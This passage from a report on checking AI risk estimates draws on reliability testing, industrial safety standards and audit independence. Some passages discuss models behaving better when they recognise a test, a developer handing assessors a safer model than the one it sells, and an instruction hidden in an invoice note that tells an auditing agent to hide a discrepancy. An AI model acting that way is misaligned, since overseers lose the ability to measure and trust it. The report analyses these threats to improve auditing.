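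The developer could try to narrow the range instead. To pass with a central estimate of $96 million, it would need to know the losses to within about 4%, which seems out of reach for a forecast of crime. A more modest reduction in uncertainty, from a factor of three to a factor of 1.5, would still double the highest estimate that passes, from $33 million to $67 million. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, calls for better risk measurement because less uncertainty would reduce the need for large safety margins.

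Decision rules work much better for performance measures. Suppose the developer's misuse filter missed 40 of 1,000 malicious test requests (4%) and the limit is 5%. The 95% interval runs from about 3% to 5.4%, so the filter fails if the whole interval must be below the limit. If the developer tests 10,000 requests and again finds a 4% miss rate, the interval shrinks to between 3.6% and 4.4%, and the filter passes. More tests of the assistant would not shrink the range around the $96 million estimate in the same way, because most of that uncertainty is about what criminals will do.

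It is also doubtful whether an expert's range is a measurement uncertainty. OIML's guide assumes that the quantity has an essentially unique true value and that the laboratory has corrected all significant known biases. Murray and colleagues explain that the ranges in SaferAI's method express an expert's uncertainty within the model. Those ranges therefore leave out the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

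The baseline for ransomware attacks on small companies shows how analysts arrive at such a range. Murray and colleagues estimated the yearly attempts per criminal group at 150 from the group's working capacity, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often a group needs a success to stay motivated, then settled on 200. For the lower bound they took roughly a third of that, 75, because capacity estimates could easily be off by a factor of three. For the upper bound they chose 500. These judgements are sensible, but they are not based on repeated measurements, so a guard band derived from them would protect only against errors the analysts had thought of.

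*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) is suitably cautious about a similar result. It estimates how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add under different release conditions, and compares these estimates with a reference of $1 billion a year. One input is a test result of 6 out of 10, up from 3 out of 10 in an earlier evaluation. If the 6 out of 10 came from ten independent attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate would run from 26% to 88%.

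For a release condition called "Trusted API", the estimated harm is at most $0.63 billion, which is below the reference under every baseline considered. This result would pass under simple acceptance. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead calls it "an audit target, not a settled verdict", partly because it depends on exposure assumptions that have no cited source. That seems right, since the figure would exceed $1 billion if the true value of a single multiplier were 60% higher than assumed.

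### How many clean tests a low failure rate needs

A failure rate is easier to establish than a dollar figure because a tester can count failures. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, cite a threshold of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. If a robot's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%, and it is approximately

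upper bound = 3 / *n*

To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the robot therefore has to handle about 30,000 items without a failure, which takes 83 hours at one item every ten seconds. If it drops one item, the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.7, and the test needs about 47,000 items in total.

Judging the answers is usually the slowest part of testing a chatbot. The last column of the table assumes that a specialist needs five minutes for each answer.

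| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure | Time to judge the trials with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 250,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 250 million hours |

An AI grader would be faster, but it also makes mistakes. If it overlooks half of the failures, 30,000 apparently clean trials show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000. UKAS suggests how a laboratory can deal with this when a result depends on judgement. In its example of a test for odours, an examiner's verdict counts only if the examiner has shown at least 99.5% reliability in a daily proficiency test. An AI developer could similarly mix known failures into the answers and check how many the grader finds.

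The clean-trial rule also rejects many good systems. A system with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 is twice as good as the limit requires, but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A system ten times better than the limit has a 74% chance. A rule that allows one failure in 47,000 trials raises these chances to 31% and 92%, and still passes a system at the limit only 5% of the time.

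The tester has to choose between these rules before the test starts. If a developer plans 30,000 trials but is prepared to extend the test to 47,000 if one failure occurs, a system exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the developer submits five such systems to separate tests of 30,000 trials and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

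### Why testing cannot establish extremely low rates

Such tests fall far short of showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1991, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Their longer paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure is too little data for a good estimate.

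Butler and Finelli also examine two possible shortcuts. One is to find and fix bugs, record how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

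The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. If the failures are independent, the probability that two versions fail together in a given hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli can say only that the probability of a system failure in an hour is between zero and about 1%. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than would be expected if failures were independent.

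AI developers rely on the same assumption when they use one model to check another. If a model lets through 1% of malicious requests and a monitor misses 1% of those it sees in tests, multiplying the two rates gives a combined rate of 1 in 10,000. But the monitor may be more likely than usual to miss the requests that get past the model. If it misses 30% of them, the combined rate is 3 in 1,000, thirty times as high.

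Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reaches a similar conclusion: the reliability that anyone can claim on scientific grounds is relatively modest. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the point in a memorable form in 1993. If software has run for 1,000 hours without a failure and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without one is only about 50%. This follows from Bayes' rule if every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand:

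P(no failure in the next *s* hours) = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

where *t* is the number of hours without a failure so far. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000 hours, a tester would need 99,000 clean ones. Somebody who is much more confident after a short test is relying on other evidence, such as knowledge of the design.

These arguments apply to extremely low rates, and many useful limits are less strict. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that such figures are important for showing that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and that engineers can obtain them in at least one meaningful case. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even their target would take only 16 days. The object-handling robot needs no such exception, because ordinary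 tests can easily show whether it meets its limit of 1 in 10,000.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down for AI

The 3/*n* rule is valid only if the trials are independent and drawn from the same conditions as real use, and the system does not change. AI tests often violate these requirements, usually in ways that make the system look safer than it is.

Test sets tend to contain many similar questions. Suppose a developer writes 300 malicious requests and has a language model produce 100 variants of each. If all the variants of a request succeed or fail together, the 30,000 trials contain only as much information as 300 independent trials. The upper bound is then 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

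Real use can also include situations that the test leaves out. For instance, 1% of a chatbot's users might write in a mixture of two languages, and the chatbot might give dangerous answers to 5% of them. The overall rate would be 5 in 10,000, five times the limit, but even a million questions in English alone could miss the problem. He and colleagues warn that simulations of robots and vehicles can likewise underestimate risk because the simulated world differs from the real one. Real-world tests avoid that difference but are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

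Attackers create a harder problem because they look for failures on purpose. He et al. distinguish conditions that hardly depend on the system, such as the weather, from adversarial ones, such as people trying to break its safety measures. A random sample works for the weather. But if one wording in a million gets past the coding assistant's safeguards, a random test of 30,000 requests has only a 3% chance of finding it, while a criminal who finds it can use it every day and sell it to others. The failure rate among criminals could then approach 100%. He et al. propose evaluating the reasonable worst case for adversarial conditions. The assistant's developer might report how long skilled attackers needed to break the safeguards, which is more relevant than an average over random requests.

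After a developer retrains a model to remove one failure, the 30,000 earlier trials are evidence about a different system. They are probably still informative, since most of the model's behaviour will be similar, but the 3/*n* rule gives no way to decide how much weight they deserve. A cautious assessor would start the count again at every release. This would take little work if software can judge the answers, but 2,500 hours each time if specialists have to do it.

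### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can also tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt typical of real use, the probe at each model's best layer identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Chaudhary and colleagues that this ability appears to increase with model size, so it is unlikely to go away.

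A model may carry this information without acting on it, so *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (June 2026) studies recognition and its effect on safety behaviour separately, in eight experiments on 37 open models. It also examines whether apparent awareness is only a reaction to prompt format. This matters in practice because a tester can change a format fairly easily. The paper concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

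If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its chance of a perfect result can be much higher. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 real requests, ten times the limit, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, only 300 of the 30,000 trials provide any information about real use, and the model has a 74% chance of a perfect result. If it recognised none of them, that chance would be practically zero. Of any further trials of the same kind, only the 1% that the model fails to recognise would add information.

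The probe results give an assessor a reason to ask for evidence that the model behaved in the test as it does elsewhere, although they do not show that current models hide dangerous behaviour to this extent. A random sample of real conversations, taken with proper privacy safeguards, can provide such evidence. It also solves the problem of unrepresentative questions, but it is available only once people are using the model. Before release, a developer can make its tests resemble real use more closely and check whether a probe can still tell the two apart. A probe's failure to do so is weaker evidence than its success, because the model may represent the difference in a form that the probe cannot detect.

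### How other industries avoid a software failure rate

Engineers in several fields have accepted that they cannot measure very low software failure rates, so they certify software based on how its makers developed it and on what protects people if it fails.

The aviation standard DO-178C assigns software to one of five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. A higher level requires more development tasks and more independent checks. At level C, for example, tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Engineers are not allowed to use the level as a failure rate in their safety calculations.

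Levels would apply quite well to AI. A health chatbot that answers questions about serious symptoms would need more independent testing and better records of its training data than a chatbot that recommends films. The coverage tests would not work for AI, because a neural network runs nearly the same instructions for every input, so a single question could run almost the whole program and reveal hardly anything about the next answer. Regulators would therefore need new tasks, and evidence that those tasks make AI systems safer.

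IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, distinguishes two kinds of faults, much as the FAA distinguishes failures from errors. Engineers calculate a failure rate for random faults, such as worn-out hardware. Systematic faults, which include all software bugs, recur whenever the same conditions arise. For these, the standard prescribes stricter development methods as the required safety level rises.

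An AI developer could follow this division by giving a failure rate for its servers and evidence of how it developed the model. The division is slightly less clear for language models, because they choose words partly at random and may answer the same question dangerously once in a thousand runs. A tester can measure that rate by repeating the question, but the result does not apply to other questions, so the rules for systematic faults still seem to fit better.

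IEC 61508 also lets suppliers of existing software use a long operating record as evidence of safety. At the third of its four safety levels, a system in continuous operation may have at most one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, a supplier needs 30 million hours without such a failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. Few industrial products accumulate that many hours, but the hypothetical health chatbot, with its billion six-minute conversations a year, would do so in under four months. Its developer would have to leave the model unchanged for that time, and somebody would have to notice every dangerous answer, which is probably harder because a user who follows bad advice may never report it.

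Medical-device makers take the most cautious approach. Under IEC 62304, the standard for developing their software, they assign the software a safety class that determines how strict its development must be. They assume that the software will fail, and base the class on how badly a failure could hurt someone and on protection outside the software. For example, if the program in an infusion pump could order ten times the right dose, a separate mechanical limiter might prevent the injury and justify a lower class.

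Under this convention, the assessor would give the developer of the coding assistant no credit for its misuse filter. The safeguards in the earlier example reduced expected losses from $96 million to $54 million, and an assessor who assumed they fail would use the $96 million figure. For the health chatbot, the assessor would assume that all 50,000 users who ask about serious symptoms receive dangerous advice. If a nurse reviewed those answers and caught 99% of the errors, 500 people would still receive bad advice. This is a worst case for planning protection, and the developer should not present it as a forecast.

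The assumption is attractive where an outside barrier is possible and a failure could kill someone. It works less well for a general-purpose model, because many of its uses have no outside barrier such as a nurse or a mechanical limiter. An assessor would then have to reject nearly every capable model, including those whose safeguards work well. Developers would also have less reason to improve safeguards that don't count in the assessment.

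Ashmore objects to relying on standards alone because engineers who can measure software reliability may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. The same objection applies here, since the miss rate of a misuse filter is easy to measure. An assessor could ignore this rate when deciding how much outside protection the assistant needs, and still require the developer to replace a filter that misses 4% of malicious requests with one that misses 1%.

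## Checking a risk estimate and the independence of the checker

The $96 million estimate comes from a risk model. No test can show how much damage criminals will do next year with a coding assistant, so checking the estimate means reviewing the model. A full review has five parts.

| Part | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Looks for kinds of attack that the developer left out |
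| Sources | Traces each input to data, or to an expert who can explain it |
| Sensitivity | Changes one input at a time and records how far the total moves |
| Reproducibility | Has another team make its own estimate from the same facts |
| Outcomes | Compares earlier forecasts with what happened |

The reviewer can use the sensitivity check to decide where to spend time. If the developer knows the number of attackers to within 20%, the estimate ranges from $77 million to $115 million. If it knows the success rate only to within a factor of three, the estimate ranges from $32 million to $288 million, so the evidence for the success rate deserves far more attention.

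Completeness matters because omissions usually make an estimate too low. If the developer overlooked a type of fraud that costs victims $10 million a year, the true total is $106 million rather than $96 million, which puts it above the assumed limit of $100 million. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in a workshop on AI risk modelling thought many current methods may produce only lower bounds for this reason. A lower bound above the limit is enough to fail a product, but one below the limit is not enough to pass it, because the true total may be higher.

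### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Some of the best evidence on reproducibility comes from the chemical industry. Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams analysed the same ammonia store in the ASSURANCE project. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. The teams came from organisations such as Britain's HSE and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas. They received the same documents, visited the site, questioned the staff and analysed a shared list of accidents, and six of them calculated probabilities.

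| Quantity | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a break between a truck and its unloading arm | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 480 years |
| Distance at which gas from a burst pressurised tank could kill | 570 m | 3,800 m |
| Average radius of the area where a resident's yearly risk of death exceeds 1 in 100,000 | 125 m | 1,310 m |
| Number of people affected in an accident with a yearly frequency of 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 2,000 |

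The frequencies for the truck's unloading arm differed by a factor of 14,000. Many of the disagreements had mundane causes. For one pipe, some teams analysed a section of 10 or 100 metres, while others analysed 800 or 900 metres. One team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed continuous use, which alone changes the frequency by a factor of 438. Some teams used the same database but took different numbers from it. A reviewer could have found all of these differences by comparing the teams' assumptions, without knowing which final figure was right.

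The teams agreed much more closely on the order of the risks. Four of the six ranked a break between a ship and its unloading arm as the most likely accident, and all six ranked a burst truck tank among the least likely. The seventh team, which counted safety barriers instead of calculating probabilities, ranked the burst tank among the most likely. Its method ignored how strong each barrier was. Counting the safeguards on an AI system has the same weakness, since three poor filters may stop fewer attacks than one good one.

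The six teams also agreed that the plant exceeded the tolerable level of risk. The criterion allowed an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year to affect up to 10 people, and even the lowest estimate was 20. But the organisers had deliberately invented a dense population close to the plant. If fewer people had lived nearby, the teams might have disagreed about whether the plant passed.

A team's own error range is a poor guide to how much estimates differ between teams. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which the range each team gave was significantly narrower than the differences between the teams. This is a reason to be wary of the ranges in AI risk models, which usually come from a single team.

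Risk estimates differ less when analysts use the same method. *Benchmark risk analysis models*, a later Dutch comparison of five sets of tools, found results largely within a factor of ten. The differences were smallest where official manuals, known as the coloured books, prescribed the method. Such agreement helps a regulator treat companies equally, but it takes measurements to show that the manuals are right. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III* describes how 21 groups compared their models of how ammonia spreads with field trials from the 1980s and 1990s. Such trials can test the calculated size of a gas cloud, but not the estimate of how often an unloading arm breaks.

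A similar exercise for AI would not be expensive. SaferAI spent about $10,000 on expert estimates for one ransomware scenario, so seven teams could do the same for about $70,000 in total. The organisers would learn how much of the disagreement between teams comes from facts about the AI system and how much from choices such as which attacks to count.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published risk figures for reactor accidents without adequate review. The figures came from the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), the first large attempt to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster from the failure rates of a plant's parts. According to an NRC history, the study took three years, cost $3 million, and was directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine, an official at the NRC's predecessor. When the NRC published the final report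 in October 1975, it said in a press release that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident.

Critics objected to the calculations and to how the study's staff had handled comments on the draft. After a congressman raised similar doubts, the NRC appointed a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the general method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. But they were sure that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. It had too little data on many failures and no good way to quantify common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once. The study was also written so unclearly that outsiders struggled to follow its reasoning,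 which hampered peer review.

The committee especially criticized the executive summary, the part most people read. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was a public statement that reactors were safe, and that nobody should have presented it as a summary of the study. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, he agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

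The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study had most likely overstated the risk, and could have understated it by at most a factor of four. Such a tight bound is hard to believe after the ammonia exercise, in which competent teams' estimates for some of the failures differed by factors of hundreds or thousands.

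In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress the agency's response (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, admitted that the peer review had been inadequate, and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also began sending the critique to anyone who asked for the study. Staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. The ammonia results support this distinction, because there too the rankings held up much better than the absolute figures.

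The decision "had a chilling effect on the staff", a senior official recalled in the NRC's history. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later revived interest in risk assessment. The accident began with a small loss of cooling water, which operators misunderstood. The study had drawn attention to both small leaks and human error, so it had been useful for identifying dangers even though nobody could rely on its overall figure.

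### Standards and peer review for nuclear risk models

The NRC now encourages risk assessment in all its regulatory work, and relies on others for part of the checking. Two engineering societies, ASME and ANS, write a standard for what a plant's risk model must contain. Qualified reviewers compare the model with the standard and record the model's strengths and weaknesses. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) explains that the agency's staff can then concentrate on the key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns instead of reviewing the whole model in depth.

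Reviewers must also examine newly developed methods. Companies that hold a newer type of licence must upgrade their risk models every four years. According to NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, the scope of a review depends on the decision. A request to leave a backup generator out of service for longer may need only part of the model, while ranking all the plant's equipment by importance to safety may need the whole model.

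This system took a long time to build. In 2009, 34 years after the Reactor Safety Study, ASME and ANS issued the standard that the NRC's 2020 guidance endorses. The NRC issued guidance for newer reactor types not cooled by ordinary water in 2022 and has since reissued it, both times on a trial basis. AI developers change their products much faster than reactor designers do, so a standard for AI risk models would probably have to cover how analysts work and document their assumptions, and leave the list of scenarios open.

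Peer review can establish that a nuclear risk model follows accepted methods, but it cannot confirm that core damage at a plant will occur once in 50,000 years rather than once in 5,000, because no plant runs long enough to test the estimate.

### Testing a bank's forecast

Bank supervisors can check some forecasts against outcomes within a year. Rules introduced in 1996 by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, let a bank use its own model to calculate how much capital it needs against trading losses. Each day, the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The bank then counts how many times its losses exceeded the forecast over about 250 trading days. If the model is accurate, this should happen two or three times.

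Up to four misses have no consequences. At five or more, the supervisor normally raises the multiplier that converts the forecast into required capital, and at ten it presumes that the model is faulty. Under the original rules, ten misses raised the multiplier from 3 to 4, so a bank with an average forecast of $100 million had to hold $400 million instead of $300 million, without anyone having to prove what was wrong with its model.

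The test can flag an accurate model and clear an inaccurate one. If the days are independent, an accurate model has an 11% chance of at least five misses in a year, and a model that misses on 2% of days, twice as often as it should, has a 44% chance of four or fewer. The test also ignores the size of each miss, so a loss just above the forecast counts the same as one that ruins the bank. But a badly wrong model seldom passes for long, and the penalty gives the bank a financial reason to improve it.

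### Which AI harms are frequent enough

A similar test for AI needs many events and somebody who observes the outcome. The examples used so far differ in both respects.

| Harm | Forecast for a year | Who observes the outcome? | Prospects for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms at the stadium | 100 | Staff who check the person's identity | Good |
| Qualified applicants whom the recruitment software rejects | 1,200 | Usually nobody, because the employer never meets them | Good only if recruiters recheck a random sample |
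| Deaths that the health chatbot contributes to | 100 | Doctors and relatives, who may not know about the chatbot | Poor without an investigation of each death |
| Successful attacks with the coding assistant | 48 | Victims, who rarely know which tools the attacker used | Poor, except for attacks that the developer can trace |
| An attack that costs more than $1 billion | 1% chance | Almost everybody | None within a useful time |

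One season is enough to check the stadium's forecast. If false alarms are independent and the forecast of 100 is right, the total should nearly always be between 70 and 130. A count of 180 would show that the forecast was wrong. An authority could then suspend the system or require a larger safety margin, much as a bank supervisor raises the capital charge.

By contrast, a forecast of the billion-dollar attack is hard to check against outcomes. If the attack's true probability is 1% a year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. If it is 10% a year, that chance is still 35%, so a regulator could learn little from ten years without an attack about which forecast was right. A regulator could pool forecasts from many companies and risks. Of 200 independent events with a forecast probability of 5% each, about ten should occur if the forecasts are right, and thirty would show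 that the forecasts were too low. But catastrophic AI risks tend to share causes, such as the release of one powerful model, so 200 forecasts may provide much less information than 200 independent ones would.

Estimates of how much AI adds to a risk are even harder to test, because they also depend on what would have happened without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect evidence about attacks without AI to become scarcer as attackers use AI in ways that outsiders don't notice. Researchers may then have to recruit volunteers and compare those given access to AI with those who are not.

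### Checking a model before a disaster

The workshop participants did not agree on a standard for validating models of catastrophic risk. A risk model that nobody has compared with outcomes is unproven, but its purpose is to prevent those outcomes. Jackson and colleagues describe several partial checks.

One check is whether a model's conclusions are stable. If ten groups of experts supply different inputs and the success rate always contributes most to the risk, the finding is at least consistent. Another check is to compare models with different structures. If they rank safeguards in the same order, a developer has good reason to start with the top one, even if their estimates of total losses differ. Neither check reveals an error that all the models share. Using language models to estimate the risks of language models has the same weakness.

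Experiments can test individual parts of a risk model. The coding assistant's model assumes that AI raises attackers' success rate from 2% to 3%. A controlled trial with 2,000 simulated attempts in each group would then be expected to produce 40 successes without AI and 60 with it. That difference is barely large enough to rule out chance, so a useful trial would need to be larger or concentrate on one difficult stage of the attack. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the trial result with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model, so that analysts can learn how wrong the estimate was.

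They also recommend a register that lists each assumption with its evidence. Suppose the developer has assumed that attackers make eight attempts a year because each attempt takes several weeks of work. If a new AI agent can do the same work in a day, the register shows which estimate is out of date. Most participants thought that estimates should be updated after changes such as a much more capable model or a new type of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule. The four-year cycle for nuclear plants would be far too slow for AI systems.

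Some participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them using their own information. An organisation that helps a developer build a model should not later audit it. Participants favoured publishing general findings and sharing sensitive details, such as the exact steps of an attack, only with trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before they have a fix, because these companies now have good reason to keep quiet.

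Some participants liked the idea of a body that combines independent risk models, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. They also saw its main drawback, which is that governments can press such a panel for cautious conclusions and AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to do the same.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A review with a sound procedure can still fail because of who carries it out. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. A false reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it. In its safety assessment, Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds.

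The severity class assigned to an MCAS failure determined how strict the rest of the analysis had to be, since aviation's targets require a catastrophic failure to be 10,000 times rarer than a major one. Classifying the failure as catastrophic would also have ruled out MCAS's dependence on one sensor, because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software in a simulator, and had considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not give this result to the FAA, although some of the employees representing the agency knew of it. The US National Transportation Safety Board also found that Boeing's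 simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

A sensitivity check that raised the assumed reaction time from a few seconds to ten would have changed the hazard class. Boeing had the evidence for this check, but the employees who had to judge that evidence on the FAA's behalf worked for Boeing, which wanted the certificate. Delegation has an advantage, since a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than any official does. In 2020 Congress kept the system but barred the FAA from delegating decisions on critical design features until the agency itself has examined the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. AI regulators could adopt a similar rule for assumptions such as how often a nurse will notice a chatbot's mistake.

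### The PIP breast implants

An assessor from outside the company can also fail if it examines only what the company presents. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe after TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved its quality system. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel specified in its approved documents. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

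TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not test the implants or inspect PIP's business records. A German patient argued in court that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although they did have to act on any sign that a device might not comply.

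EU law has since become stricter, and notified bodies for medical devices must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. An AI developer could commit a similar fraud by giving the assessor a safer version of its model than the one it sells. As an equivalent of the unannounced visit, the assessor could buy access as an ordinary customer and compare the answers with those from the version it was given.

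### Three kinds of independence

At Boeing, the reviewers depended on the company for their jobs, while TÜV Rheinland depended on PIP for its evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading such weaknesses separately in audits of AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision. It adds a third kind of dependence: an auditor that also uses AI may rely on a system that shares components with the one under audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander call these components the "substrate", which includes the underlying model, the safeguards and the software tools.

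| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two AI systems share | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, safeguards and tools | The agent, which gives its own account |
| 1 | The same organisation, through another team | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The provider, which keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody, once an outside witness has registered the records |
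| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No trained component | Nobody, even before registration, because secure hardware proves which code produced the records |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An auditor appointed by a regulator would receive a 3 for control, but its overall grade would still be 0 if it used the audited company's own AI model and believed the agent's account of its actions. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that somebody who wants an undeserved good result needs to exploit only one weakness, so strength elsewhere doesn't help. If a company won't reveal which model it uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1.

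Their classification of notified bodies seems too generous. They give these bodies a 3 for control, but by their own definitions the score should be 2, because under the AI Act the provider normally chooses its notified body and pays the fee, as PIP did.

### Why an auditor with the same model misses the same faults

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the example of an agent that checks invoices. A dishonest supplier hides an instruction in a note, telling the agent not to report a discrepancy. If a second agent built on the same model reads the same note, the instruction will probably work on it too.

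Suppose the first agent misses 100 of 1,000 faults, and 90 of those misses come from weaknesses in the model it shares with the second agent. The second agent misses the same 90 and catches nearly all of the other ten, so it finds only about 10% of what the first agent missed. A reviewer with the same overall error rate but unrelated weaknesses would find 90%.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If every pair of reviewers has a correlation of ρ between their errors, *n* reviewers are worth

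*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. This implies a correlation of about 0.44, and at that level even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.3. Buying models from different companies therefore reduces the problem without removing it. For this reason, the top grade requires either a varied group of models or an ordinary program for the most important checks, for example one that compares invoices with orders by fixed rules.

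Kohli's judges graded text, so the correlation may differ in an audit. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, also pointed out that correlations between pairs do not determine how a larger panel performs. With the same correlation, nine reviewers might together miss 4.6% of all faults or only 0.9%, depending on whether some faults are impossible for any reviewer to find or only hard to find. Researchers would have to test panels of at least three reviewers to tell which is the case.

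### Which of the figures rest on assumptions

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how many of the agent's missed faults various audits would find and report. They chose most of the inputs themselves and state that the results are not measurements of any real system. All the figures below assume that the agent misses 10% of faults.

| Result | Main assumptions | How far it can move |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team with an AI auditor of the same family reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see | Shared weaknesses cause 90% of the misses, and the team reports 60% of what it finds | 2.0% to 15.7% |
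| An outside firm with different models and secure records reports at least 77.3% of every type of fault | Shared weaknesses cause 5% of the misses, and the firm reports 90% of what it finds | Down to 45.8% if mixing models helps less than assumed |
| The internal team finds none of the cases in which an operator rewrote the log | The operator can rewrite the log without leaving a trace | Does not depend on the chosen percentages |

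The last result is the most useful because it follows from the design of the audit. Skill cannot help an auditor whose only evidence is a log that the culprit has rewritten. The gap between 5.9% and 77.3% makes it plausible that shared components matter, but neither figure measures the performance of a real audit.

The weakest-link rule can also lead a buyer who looks only at the overall grade to choose the worse audit. In the same calculations, an internal team with different models and secure records finds at least 51.6% of every type of fault but receives an overall grade of 1. An outside firm with a 2 in all three respects finds as little as 45.8% of some types but receives an overall grade of 2. For this reason, Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades, and they treat their own suggested minimum grades for risky systems as provisional.

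A secure signature proves that nobody has changed a record, but not that the record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitors web pages and had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of each page. They propose that every important record should state what it covers and what it leaves out. The calculations also ignore false alarms, so an auditor who reported every invoice as fraudulent would get a perfect result.

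### Who pays the auditor

The usual safeguard is that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers this insufficient because the auditor may still hope for another contract or continued access to the company's models. It recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and that people who move between developers and auditors wait before taking part in an audit.

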